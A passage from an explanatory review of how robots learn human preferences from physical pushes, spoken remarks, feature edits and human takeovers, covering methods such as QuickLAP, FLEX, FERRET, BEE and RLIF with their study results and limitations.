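| One cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Several of each, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

The full method cut the push-only robot's error by 70% and 87% in the two simplest scenes, which fits the reduction of more than 70% reported in the paper's abstract, but by only 23% and 35% in the two scenes with other cars. Even so, it learned quickly, and its average error after one correction was lower than that of either alternative after four.

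Clearer remarks reduced the error more. The average error was 0.514 for the push alone, 0.277 for the push with "Be careful", and 0.167 for the push with "Steer clear of the cone". Even "Be careful", which names no object, removed almost half of the error, because the language model was also given the features the driver had just changed.

Some of the improvement may come from larger steps rather than better understanding. The language model can propose a shift up to five times as large as the change the push caused. In these scenes the true weight on cones was 20 or 40, while the weight on staying in lane was at most 2.5. A method that raises the cone weight faster will approach those proportions sooner. This would also explain why the mask, which chooses the right features but doesn't enlarge the step, helped so much less. A push-only robot with a higher learning rate would have been a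 useful comparison.

### Twelve experts and fifteen newcomers

Abi Nader and colleagues also tested a version that removed the push from the formula and kept only the shift suggested by the words. In simulation, it performed as well as the full method. Its error was 0.043 on the arm task and 0.202 in the four-lane scene, compared with 0.044 and 0.206 for the full method.

This version's name, "Language Only", is misleading because the language model still received the list of feature changes that the push had caused and could base its proposal on them. When the researchers removed that list, the error rose considerably, since "Stay away!" doesn't specify what to stay away from.

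Twelve expert users then corrected a simulated robot arm three times with each method, using a SpaceMouse (a knob that moves in three dimensions) and a microphone. The words-only version again came close to the full method, and both did better than the push alone.

The result was different with 15 non-experts, who used a steering wheel and pedals to correct the simulated car. The full method learned weights with significantly lower error than the versions that used only the words (p = 0.015) or only the push (p = 0.040). Participants also ranked it above both (p = 0.048 and p = 0.022). They found it more understandable and more collaborative than learning from the push alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. Having to steer and explain at the same time may have made it less convenient.

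The push started to matter because real drivers' feedback was harder to interpret than the simulated feedback. In simulation, the remarks were all about avoiding something, and the corrections came from a planner that had the true weights, so the language model received a clean list of changes and a remark that fitted it. Real drivers said things like "move to the right lane". The robot's features include how well the car stays centred in its lane, but not which lane it is in, so the language model had to infer what the driver cared about.

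Suppose the language model predicts that the cone is relevant and proposes a small shift of 0.2 with a confidence of only 0.24, which gives a variance of 10. If the push again raises the cone feature by 0.6, the full method changes the cone weight by (10 × 0.6 + 0.2) / 11, or 0.56. Without the push in the formula, the change is 0.2 / 11, or 0.02. The full method therefore learns mostly from the push when the language model has low confidence, while the version without the push learns almost nothing.

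This fix depends on the mask marking the correct features. If the model takes "the right lane" literally and marks only lane centring as relevant, the cone weight doesn't change, and the lane weight falls because the driver left the middle of the lane to follow their own advice. A remark about something missing from the robot's list of features raises further problems that a better mask can't solve.

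The two user studies also differ in task as well as expertise. The experts controlled an arm and the newcomers drove a car, which may account for part of the difference in results. Fifteen people is a small group, and each used each method in only one of three scenes, although the simulated errors varied greatly between scenes. The newcomers' results are moderate evidence that the push is worth keeping in the formula. Nobody in either study touched a physical robot arm. A push on one would probably be harder to interpret, because a hand can twist, tilt and pull at once.

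### When the push and the words disagree

Suppose the driver says "stay away from the cones" while steering towards one. The push now lowers the cone feature by 0.6, and the words still suggest raising the weight by 0.8. With a prior precision of 1, the outcome depends entirely on the language model's confidence:

| Confidence | Language variance | Change in cone weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.1 | +0.67 |
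| 0.50 | 1 | +0.10 |
| 0.24 | 10 | −0.47 |

The robot follows the words at high confidence and the push at low confidence. At a confidence of about 0.46, the two cancel out, and the robot continues as if it had received neither.

Averaging the push and the words makes sense if both are noisy measurements of the same wish. It gives the wrong result when the robot should ignore one of them. If a driver steers towards a cone because a cyclist has appeared on the other side, the robot should ignore the push, and if the transcription has dropped the word "don't", it should ignore the words.

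The formula can't detect a conflict between the two signals. In this kind of calculation, the remaining uncertainty depends on the prior precision and the language variance, not on how far apart the signals are, so the robot is equally sure of its new weight whether they agree or contradict each other. QuickLAP keeps only the best estimate anyway, so it has no measure of uncertainty that could trigger a clarifying question such as "Did you mean the cone?"

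The language model could detect the problem before the formula does, since it receives the feature changes along with the remark, and it might then return a lower confidence. However, the published instructions tell it only to be conservative, not to look for contradictions, and every remark in the driving simulations had the same purpose as the push. It is therefore unclear how QuickLAP behaves in a real conflict.

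A milder kind of mismatch arises when the words concern something that the push didn't affect. To keep learning stable, Abi Nader and colleagues limit each proposed shift to five times the size of the change in that feature:

$$|\mu_i| \le 5\,|\Delta\Phi_i|$$

In QuickLAP, words can explain or strengthen a push, but they can't add a separate request. For example, someone might push the arm away from a laptop and add "and a bit slower, please". If the push didn't change the speed, the limit for speed is zero, so the robot ignores the request, however clearly the person made it.

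### Is the language model's confidence reliable?

The quality of the update depends on the accuracy of the proposed shift and its confidence value. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the shift is correct on average and that the confidence reflects its likely error, but they call calibration an open challenge. The limit on shifts weakens the first assumption because it shrinks large proposals even when they are correct.

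Overconfidence makes the language model's mistakes more harmful. If the push is +0.6, as in the original example, and the cone weight should rise by 0.8, the model might wrongly propose an increase of 2.0 at every confidence level. With a confidence of 0.24, the push dominates and the weight rises by 0.73, close to the right amount. With a confidence of 0.5 it rises by 1.3, and with 0.76 by 1.87, more than twice the right amount.

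The confidence is a number that GPT-4o writes in reply to a prompt. The lower errors for clearer remarks don't show that this number is accurate, since a clear remark also leads to a better proposal. To check it directly, the designer could collect many corrections for which the true change is known, group them by stated confidence and measure the error in each group. If proposals with a confidence of 0.76 had an error variance of 1 instead of 0.1, the designer could adjust the conversion.

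### If the person changes their mind

QuickLAP also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same during an interaction. Its user studies couldn't test this, because participants saw the desired behaviour beforehand and tried to reproduce it. Bajcsy and colleagues fixed the goal in the same way.

The update is more flexible than the assumption of fixed preferences suggests. QuickLAP starts each update with the same precision, so an equal and opposite correction after the first cone correction lowers the weight by 0.78 and cancels the first one completely. If preferences really were fixed, the robot should become more certain with every correction and change the weight less each time. The first cone correction would raise the precision from 1 to 11, and the opposite correction would then lower the weight by only 0.41, leaving about half of the first correction's effect in place.

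This helps when a person has changed their mind, but it also means that after a hundred consistent corrections, one misheard remark can still move the weight as far as the first correction did.

Two opposite pushes can also be parts of one correction rather than a change of mind. To get a mug around a laptop, a person may push the arm outwards and then, a moment later, back in towards the shelf. A robot that treats these pushes separately will raise the weight on avoiding the laptop and then lower it again. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) has the robot reason about successive pushes together. QuickLAP, like the 2017 method, processes them one by one. The moment a correction begins is also informative, since people react late, but neither method uses it.

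A spoken change of mind is harder still for QuickLAP. Suppose the person presses the arm down and says "keep it low", and the robot raises the weight on closeness to the counter. Then they let go and say, "No, wait, the height was fine." Without a push, every feature change is zero, so the limit reduces every proposed shift to zero. To correct the robot, the person would have to lift the arm back up while explaining that they had been wrong to press it down. Abi Nader and colleagues leave remarks without a push to future work.

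## Corrections that the robot's known features cannot explain

Suppose a person wants the robot to carry a mug along the right side of the counter, except where a laptop is in the way. They push the arm left beside the laptop and right everywhere else. If the robot's only relevant feature is how far left the arm travels, the left push might raise that feature's weight by 0.5 and the right push might lower it by 0.5. The weight ends at zero, as if the person didn't care where the arm went.

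The person was consistent, but the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, so more pushes don't help. If it had one, the left push might raise that feature by 0.6 and "left" by 0.5, while the right push, far from the laptop, would change only "left". A robot that updates one feature per push would then learn both to keep right and to stay away from the laptop.

### Checking whether any known feature explains a push

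A robot can at least detect when its known features don't explain a person's push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the robot to hold a mug lower will press down on its arm. If they push mostly sideways and the mug drops a little, they probably weren't trying to change its height.

For each push, the robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then compares the two:

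$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,\big(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

Here $u_H$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest equivalent push, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. β is the reliability number from the noisily rational model, which the robot now estimates for each push instead of treating as fixed.

As a simplified example, take a push in three dimensions and a robot that knows only about height, which only downward force can change. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared effort of 10, compared with 9 for pushing 3 units straight down, so β is 3 / (2 × 1) = 1.5. If the sideways force is 4 units instead, the squared effort is 25 and β falls to 3 / (2 × 16), or about 0.09, because more of the push is force that height cannot explain.

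To find out which values of β indicate a real problem, the researchers recorded pushes from 12 people, who tried to correct a cup's height, its angle or its distance from their body. They then ran the estimate as if the robot knew about only some of these features. β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). From this data the robot calculates a probability $p$ that its features explain a new push, and changes each weight by

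$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\, p\, \Delta\Phi_i$$

This is the 2017 rule when $p$ = 1. With $p$ = 0.1 and α = 1, a feature change of 0.6 moves the weight by only 0.06.

In the user study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot had a feature that represented the problem. When it lacked the feature, the cautious robot moved significantly closer to the desired way than a robot that learned fully from every push (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, caution made no detectable difference (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot, but they didn't think it understood them better. They were right, because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing and doesn't teach it what the person meant.

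*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same user study and adds tests with demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a cupboard to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from the laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the robot had low confidence in all the weights it considered.

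The method failed when the person started in a different position and the arm's task stayed the same. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. When a known feature overlaps with a missing one in this way, the robot can attribute the correction to the known feature and fail to detect that another is missing.

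### Teaching the missing feature by hand

A robot with low confidence can either ignore the push or stop and ask. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for feature traces, which are short movements that show only the missing feature. For the laptop, the person holds the arm above it, then moves the arm away until the distance feels safe, and repeats this in several directions.

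A neural network then learns to give the feature a value between 0 and 1 that falls along each trace. It learns by applying the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of positions, treating the earlier position as the one where the feature is stronger. An average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, which gave 741 pairs, so ten traces can be enough. The robot adds the new feature to its list and uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

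In three tasks with a real arm, this approach produced more accurate rewards than a neural network trained on full demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught useful features in a simulator. But the researchers told them which feature to teach, and a person who has just pushed an arm aside may find it harder to identify the reason. Some reasons, such as comfort, are also too abstract to show by moving an arm. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) later extended the approach to let people teach features one at a time before the robot learns the task.

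### Editing the feature list with a sentence

People can usually name a laptop more easily than they can trace the space around it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that edits the robot's feature list in response to a person's remark.

Suppose someone has asked for coffee, and the robot's list includes the distance to a bowl but nothing about the laptop. The person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX sends GPT-4o the remark, the task, any earlier remarks and a description of the scene. The language model then edits the list in three steps:

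1. **Add.** It decides whether the current features already cover the remark. If they don't, it proposes one new feature, here the distance to the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
2. **Generalise.** It states the purpose of the remark in at most two sentences and broadens any feature that serves the same purpose. "Distance to the laptop" becomes "distance to electronics".
3. **Mask.** It considers each feature separately and removes those the robot doesn't need, here the distance to the bowl.

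The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature. The person's words determine only which features count, so FLEX ignores "even further" in an instruction like "stay even further away from the laptop".

FLEX adds features first, then generalises them, then masks, and this order prevents some mistakes. If it generalised before adding, it would add the laptop feature too late to widen it, so the feature would stay specific to laptops. If it masked before generalising, a remark about a phone could delete the laptop feature before FLEX could widen it to cover both devices.

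The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid, in seven situations that called for different edits. In the kitchen version, the robot has to avoid a hot stove and a kettle but can ignore the fridge, and the remark is "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared FLEX with three alternatives. The method from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) only adds features. Another starts with a long list and only masks. The last uses a single prompt that tells GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list. On a scale from 0 for the worst behaviour to 1 for the best, the average scores were:

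| Edits needed | Adding only | Masking only | Single prompt | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The methods limited to one kind of edit were bound to perform badly, because the researchers designed most of the situations to need another kind. The single prompt is a fairer comparison because it could make any edit. It nearly matched FLEX in one situation but did poorly in the simplest one, so the separate steps seem to make the language model more dependable.

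In 105 further trials of each step on its own, the adding step produced the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, the generalising step 5.7% and the masking step 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one remark in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

### Five remarks about a cup of coffee

In a second simulation, a robot arm received a series of five remarks, and the objects on the table changed between them. One series went like this:

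1. Only a bowl is on the table. The person mistakenly thinks it matters and says, "Go near the bowl." FLEX adds a feature for closeness to the bowl.
2. A laptop appears. The person says, "Don't spill on my laptop," and FLEX adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl now overlaps with the laptop, so the two features pull the arm in opposite directions. The person says, "Wait, ignore the bowl now," and FLEX masks the bowl feature.
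4. A phone appears beside the laptop. The arm avoids both, and the person is satisfied.
5. The laptop is gone, and the arm no longer avoids the phone. The person says, "Don't spill on my phone too," and FLEX widens the laptop feature to electronics.

At stage 4 the robot behaved correctly without having the concept the person had in mind. It avoided the phone only because the phone was next to the laptop. Since there was nothing to correct, feedback on that behaviour could not have revealed the missing concept.

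Across this series and two similar ones, one with a lit candle and one with a bowling ball, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two remarks and kept it. The other methods got worse as remarks accumulated, partly because they added irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the adding-only method for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. They rated it significantly higher than the masking-only method only for understanding their intent. They didn't find FLEX significantly easier to use than either method.

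For the real-robot test, the researchers combined these typed corrections with demonstrations experts had recorded on a physical Franka arm. FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each series. This shows that the method can handle people's actual wording and real arm movements, but nobody corrected a physical robot and saw it respond.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person may not know how to put their objection into words. If they drag the arm away from a laptop, they also move it away from anything beside the laptop, so the correction doesn't show which object they were concerned about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* avoids this ambiguity by keeping the robot's motion fixed and having the person move the laptop.

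The system, called FERRET, works in extended reality, where a person can move virtual objects around a virtual robot. Like Feature Expansive Reward Learning, it learns from traces, but a trace can show either the arm moving away from the laptop or the laptop moving away from the arm. One version, the relational model, describes each object by its position relative to the gripper and by properties such as "open", "fragile" or "hot". In this description, sliding the laptop right looks the same as moving the gripper left. Two other versions use a graph network, which learns the relations between objects itself.

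In the most useful experiment, a cup that the robot didn't need to avoid stood next to the laptop. When the arm moved in the traces, all the models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. When the laptop moved instead, the relational model learned to avoid roughly the right area around it, while the graph networks learned to avoid too wide an area. The original Feature Expansive Reward Learning model failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

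The graph networks did better than the original model when the laptop mattered only if the robot was carrying an open cup. With a closed cup, they correctly learned almost no preference, while the original model treated both cups alike because it had no information about whether a cup was open. This experiment used arm movements rather than environment edits, so it shows the value of a richer description of the scene, not of the edits.

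The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet studied how other people would edit a scene. Real edits may be messier, since someone who moves a laptop out of the way may also tidy up the cup. Some edits, such as sliding a stove across a kitchen, are possible only in a virtual scene.

Even a clean edit, which identifies the object, doesn't always show which relation mattered. If the person slides the laptop away from the arm and it ends up further from a full glass too, they may have been worried about the arm or the glass. The edit also doesn't show whether they would have moved a phone.

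### Electronic, or just metal?

The phone raises the question of how far a lesson should extend. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), which FLEX builds on in its approach to generalising, gives a similar example. A robot that has seen people keep coffee away from a laptop may learn "avoid laptops" when they meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". The narrow lesson would put the phone at risk. But FLEX's version, "avoid electronics", can be too broad because it leaves out the liquid. A robot that applied this rule to other tasks would detour around the phone even when carrying a dry tea towel.

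FLEX can also choose the wrong property when it generalises from the list supplied for each object. In the published coffee scene, the laptop is "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", the phone is "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic", and the bowl is "wooden". If FLEX generalised from "laptop" to "metal" instead of "electronic", the robot would still correctly avoid the laptop and the phone and ignore the bowl. A better test would include an object that is metal but not electronic, such as a spoon, which would reveal the error.

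Amin and colleagues reduce this risk by showing the language model both what the person did and what an ordinary planner would have done in the same scenes, to help it infer the purpose behind the difference. This still relies on the model's common sense. FLEX works well for widely shared preferences but less well for personal ones. If the wooden bowl is a family heirloom, a language model is unlikely to infer that the robot must keep coffee away from it.

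### What the person didn't mention

A more serious risk is that FLEX removes a feature just because the latest remark was about something else. FLEX uses a masking prompt to decide whether each feature belongs to the "minimal set" the robot needs. In the prompt's example, a robot told to go to a book should keep only the features about the book. But a person who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" may also want the arm to stay low and not mention it because the arm is already low.

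QuickLAP also has a mask, but a masking mistake does less damage there because a masked feature keeps its old weight. In FLEX, a masked feature drops out of the reward, and new demonstrations can't restore it because the robot learns weights only for the features that remain. The prompt includes earlier remarks, which should protect anything the person has asked for before, but it offers less protection to a feature that came from the designer and that nobody has needed to mention.

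The robot could check demonstrations before it deletes anything. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses the fact that people tend to keep a feature steady when they care about it. If the arm stays low in every demonstration, its height probably matters, even if no one has said so. The robot asks about the features that vary widely.

In a study with 12 people and a real arm, demonstrations given after the robot named the uncertain feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after people watched the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The effects are small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature. Still, FLEX already collects demonstrations, so it could keep any feature that people hold steady and ask about the rest.

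### A missing concept, noise or a change of mind?

A low β doesn't show that a feature is missing, because a clumsy push also wastes effort. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong feature list from a wrong model of the person. In one of their tests, people lowered a cup gradually towards the table, while the robot's height feature favoured lowering it at once. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature, and it identified the preference clearly only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

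A longer feature list makes the problem worse in another way, because some combination of features will nearly always fit a single push. The robot needs several corrections in varied situations, so that a wrong explanation eventually fails to fit one of them.

With enough pushes, their pattern can help distinguish these explanations. Random errors should not depend much on where the laptop is. A missing concept should produce left pushes whenever the laptop is near, and a change of mind should produce left pushes up to some moment and right pushes afterwards. Suppose the robot receives eight pushes, and the four near the laptop all go left while the four elsewhere all go right. Random pushes would produce that pattern or its reverse with a probability of only 1 in 128.

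But a robot that searches for an explanation tests many candidates. If it compared eight random pushes with 100 unrelated concepts, it would have a 54% chance of finding at least one perfect match. A language model can discard implausible candidates, such as the colour of the curtains, but it may also discard an unusual preference.

The timing of a correction can also mislead the robot. If someone takes the laptop away after the fourth push and the person then starts pushing right, the robot may lack a concept that involves the laptop, or the person may have changed their mind. Both explanations fit equally well. Bobu and colleagues leave changes of mind to future work, and the researchers in the FLEX study gave participants a fixed preference to work towards. The robot could find out by asking, or by repeating the motion once the laptop is back. If the person pushes left again, the laptop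 is the better explanation.

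## What a takeover says about the moments before it

Suppose the robot lifts the mug, turns towards the upper shelf and carries it steadily until a row of glasses blocks the way. The robot hovers for three seconds, then the person takes the controls, steers the mug round the glasses and sets it down. The robot's log records exactly when the person took over, but not what they objected to. It could have been the hovering, the route or the turn towards that shelf several seconds earlier.

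The robot could treat the takeover as a demonstration and copy it, or draw the weaker conclusion that the person's way was better than its own plan. It could also treat the takeover as a complaint about the actions that led to it and penalise them, or as a hint about what to try next time. The choice depends on when people step in and how well they steer the robot.

### When people step in

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, participants each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm at any time. Left alone, the competent version of the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts and the incompetent version in 25%. People stopped the competent robot sooner, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and let it continue for longer. When the robot took a direct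 path, people stepped in with 14% of the path left for the competent version and 5% for the incompetent one. They also interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent one.

The study also varied the motion's legibility, which is how early an observer can tell where the arm is heading. Legible motion, which exaggerates the direction of the target, didn't make people significantly better at predicting failure. The difference in timing also appeared with legible motion, but the study reports no such difference for robots that hid their goal by first moving towards other holes.

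The study's figures for missed corrections are doubtful. It reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts, so if people missed 11.3% of those, about a quarter of the attempts they left alone would have been failures. The study reports 4.1%. The figures are consistent if the study swapped the labels on two measures, the share of failures that people missed and the share of uncorrected attempts that failed. People would then have missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, which would reverse the finding.

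The result on timing doesn't depend on those figures, and it is a problem for any robot that treats its actions in a fixed number of seconds before each takeover as mistakes. As the robot improves, people step in earlier and for smaller faults, so the right number of seconds keeps changing.

The delay can also be long. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people doing the same task. Many of them waited until the arm had nearly finished, although when the robot was going to the wrong hole, its plan had been wrong from the start. The researchers trained a model to predict the moment of correction from seven measures of the robot's motion. Leaving out the distance to the target improved the predictions for all but the latest corrections, while leaving out whether the arm was heading straight for the target often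 made the predictions worse. People apparently pay more attention to how the robot is moving than to how far it still has to go.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a project at the University of Washington and Toyota Research Institute, found a related pattern in robots that were still learning. Eight people experienced in remote control each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 transitions, or single steps. For each task, the researchers trained a reference value function, $V^*$, which estimates how close the robot is to success.

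The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. The change in value over several steps was not, since people tended to step in after the value had levelled off or dropped. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model of the supervisor. It measures progress as the change in value over the last $k$ steps:

$$p_t = V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$$

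The simulated supervisor steps in with probability α when $p_t$ falls below a threshold δ, and with probability β otherwise. The best fit had $k$ = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because δ is negative, the fitted model responds to a clear setback rather than a standstill.

On new data, the model flagged 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A model that looked only at the latest action flagged 45%, and 11% of its alarms were correct. Recent progress is the better predictor, though still a weak one. The instructions may also have influenced the result, since the researchers describe participants as intervening when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress. Even so, the model was a useful stand-in for people. When it supervised six learning methods, their final success rates ranked in the same order as under four human supervisors.

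### How good are the corrections?

People in the pilot often didn't steer well when they took over, although a robot that copies takeovers relies on them to do so. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that the task would take, on average, 1.91 times as long after an action in an ordinary demonstration as after the best available action. For actions during takeovers, the average was 3.16 times as long. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases.

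People also chose different actions from the trained policy at the same points in the task, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. Either grasp can work, but a robot that copies some of each may do neither well. However, the value function used to rate these actions came from a robot's training, so it may undervalue approaches that this robot seldom tried.

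Other teams have seen real robots perform worse after learning to copy takeovers. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose operators take over using whole-body motion capture. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hands back at first, while they adapted to its posture. A policy trained to imitate the takeovers became hesitant too, and did worse than the original policy on both tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), Fang, Huang and colleagues found that imitation did worse than the starting policy on two of three tasks. In simulation, however, Teegavarapu and colleagues found copying competitive when the supervisor was perfect.

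An older approach, in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), still uses imitation learning but weights the data by when people intervened. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), this method treats takeovers partly as evidence of how much people trusted the robot. The competence study complicates this interpretation, because people were quicker to interrupt the better robot. The researchers suggest that people expected more of it.

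### Copying only the consistent parts

A correction can be reliable in one respect and haphazard in another. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, estimate this separately for each action dimension, such as the position of one joint. A frozen VLA proposes an action, and a small network adjusts it. A second network, trained on past corrections, predicts how a person would change the proposal and how much such changes vary. The adjusting network then looks for the most rewarding action, subject to

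$$\rho = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{(a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

where $a_i$ is the robot's action in dimension $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted corrected action, $\sigma_i$ is the predicted spread of people's corrections and $D$ is the number of dimensions.

For example, one joint might have a spread of 0.1 and another a spread of 0.3, with the limit ε set to 0.3. If the robot departs from the predicted correction by 0.1 on the first joint, ρ is 0.5, which is over the limit. The same departure on the second joint gives a ρ of 0.06, so the robot is free to try it. A threefold difference in spread is realistic. When an operator corrected a robot that was plugging in a phone charger, the corrections varied about three times as much on the least consistent of seven joints as on the most consistent.

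Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RLT, a method that puts the person's action in place of the VLA's proposal in the training data. Both had the same amount of robot time:

| Task | Starting policy | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 100% |
| Hang up a snack packet | 0% | 22% | 85% |
| Align a cloth | 37% | 73% | 90% |
| Place a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 90% |

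Direct imitation of the corrections reduced success on the charger from 90% to 63%. Applying one limit to all dimensions together worked as well as BEE on the charger but far worse on the snack packet. This is good evidence that the separate limits matter when the starting policy is poor.

However, people can also be consistent about things that don't matter. A person may always lift the mug high because the controller makes that easy, and BEE would then keep the robot close to that height. Training with several operators could expose such habits, but Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work. BEE also learns only from what the person did after taking over, so it doesn't look for the earlier mistake.

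### Comparing moments before and after the takeover

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used what happened before and after the takeover, without assuming that the person steered perfectly. It turned each of 876 corrections from the same 120 people into preference pairs. All of the corrections began in the first 90% of the robot's path.

After the takeover, the person's motion counts as better than the motion the robot had planned. One version compares the two paths as wholes, and another compares them at 30 matched points. Before the takeover, the pairs depend on how the person's opinion of the robot is supposed to have changed:

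- Under the steady-decline hypothesis, each moment was worse than the one before it.
- Under the peak-and-drop hypothesis, things improved up to some moment and then got worse. Nobody observes that peak, so the algorithm alternates between estimating it and relearning the values.

These hypotheses differ on which of the robot's actions were at fault. Suppose the robot lifted the mug, turned, carried it and hovered before the person took over. If quality declined steadily, the turn was worse than the lift and the carry was worse than the turn. Under peak-and-drop, the peak could come at the end of the carry, and only the hovering would be at fault.

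Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values could identify the person's goal and predict the time left until the takeover. In both columns, lower is better:

| Source of the pairs | Error in the inferred goal (KL divergence) | Error in timing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| After: matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 |
| After: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Before: peak-and-drop | 0.24 | 1.11 |

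These figures come from the tests the researchers used to choose between versions. Motion after the takeover was best for finding the goal, and motion before it was best for predicting when people would step in. A system that kept both sets of values did well on both tests, though not significantly better than the best single source on either. It worked about equally well for people whose corrections it had not trained on.

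The success of steady decline doesn't prove that people's opinions fall steadily. The robots in this experiment that went to the wrong hole were heading there from the start, so a steady decline suited them. Peak-and-drop might better fit a robot that carries a mug well for five seconds and then gets stuck. The training procedure also used the correct goals, so the values didn't come from the preference pairs alone. Nobody has yet trained a robot with these values.

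The place where the person lets go may be the simplest clue to what they objected to. In the study of correction timing, people usually released the gripper very close to the intended target, and knowing when they had stepped in added nothing. Someone who steers the mug round the glasses but leaves it on the shelf the robot was heading for probably objected to the robot's path, while someone who leaves it on another shelf probably objected to its destination. Timing is more useful before the release, when it improved the robot's early guess at the goal if combined with where the person grasped the arm and which way they first moved it, except when the latest corrections were included.

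### Passing blame back to the mistake

A robot can also treat the start of a takeover as a penalty. *RLIF* (2023) does this with a negative reward, which ordinary value learning passes back to earlier actions. Because the reward comes from the expert's decisions to intervene, the method needs no reward function for the task.

Given enough attempts, comparing each action's value with the average at that point can identify the action to blame for a takeover. Suppose the robot turns to the upper shelf half the time, and the person always takes over two steps later. The other half of the time, it turns to the lower shelf and nobody intervenes. With a takeover penalty of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the turn to the upper shelf is worth 0.9² × −1 = −0.81 and the turn to the lower shelf is worth 0. The average is about −0.41, so the upper turn has an advantage of about −0.41 and the lower turn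 about +0.41. The steady carry after the upper turn is closer in time to the takeover, but its advantage is 0 because by then the person was going to intervene whatever the robot did.

Identifying which earlier choice led to a takeover requires attempts that differ in that choice and a person who intervenes consistently, and real training often provides neither. When four people supervised the methods in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available.

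The start of the takeover may also be the wrong place for the penalty. ROVE puts it at the end of the operator's hesitant first movements, so that these count as part of the failure rather than the recovery. When the penalty was moved to the start of the takeover, success at wiping the whiteboard fell from 13 of 20 attempts (65%) to 10 of 20 (50%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

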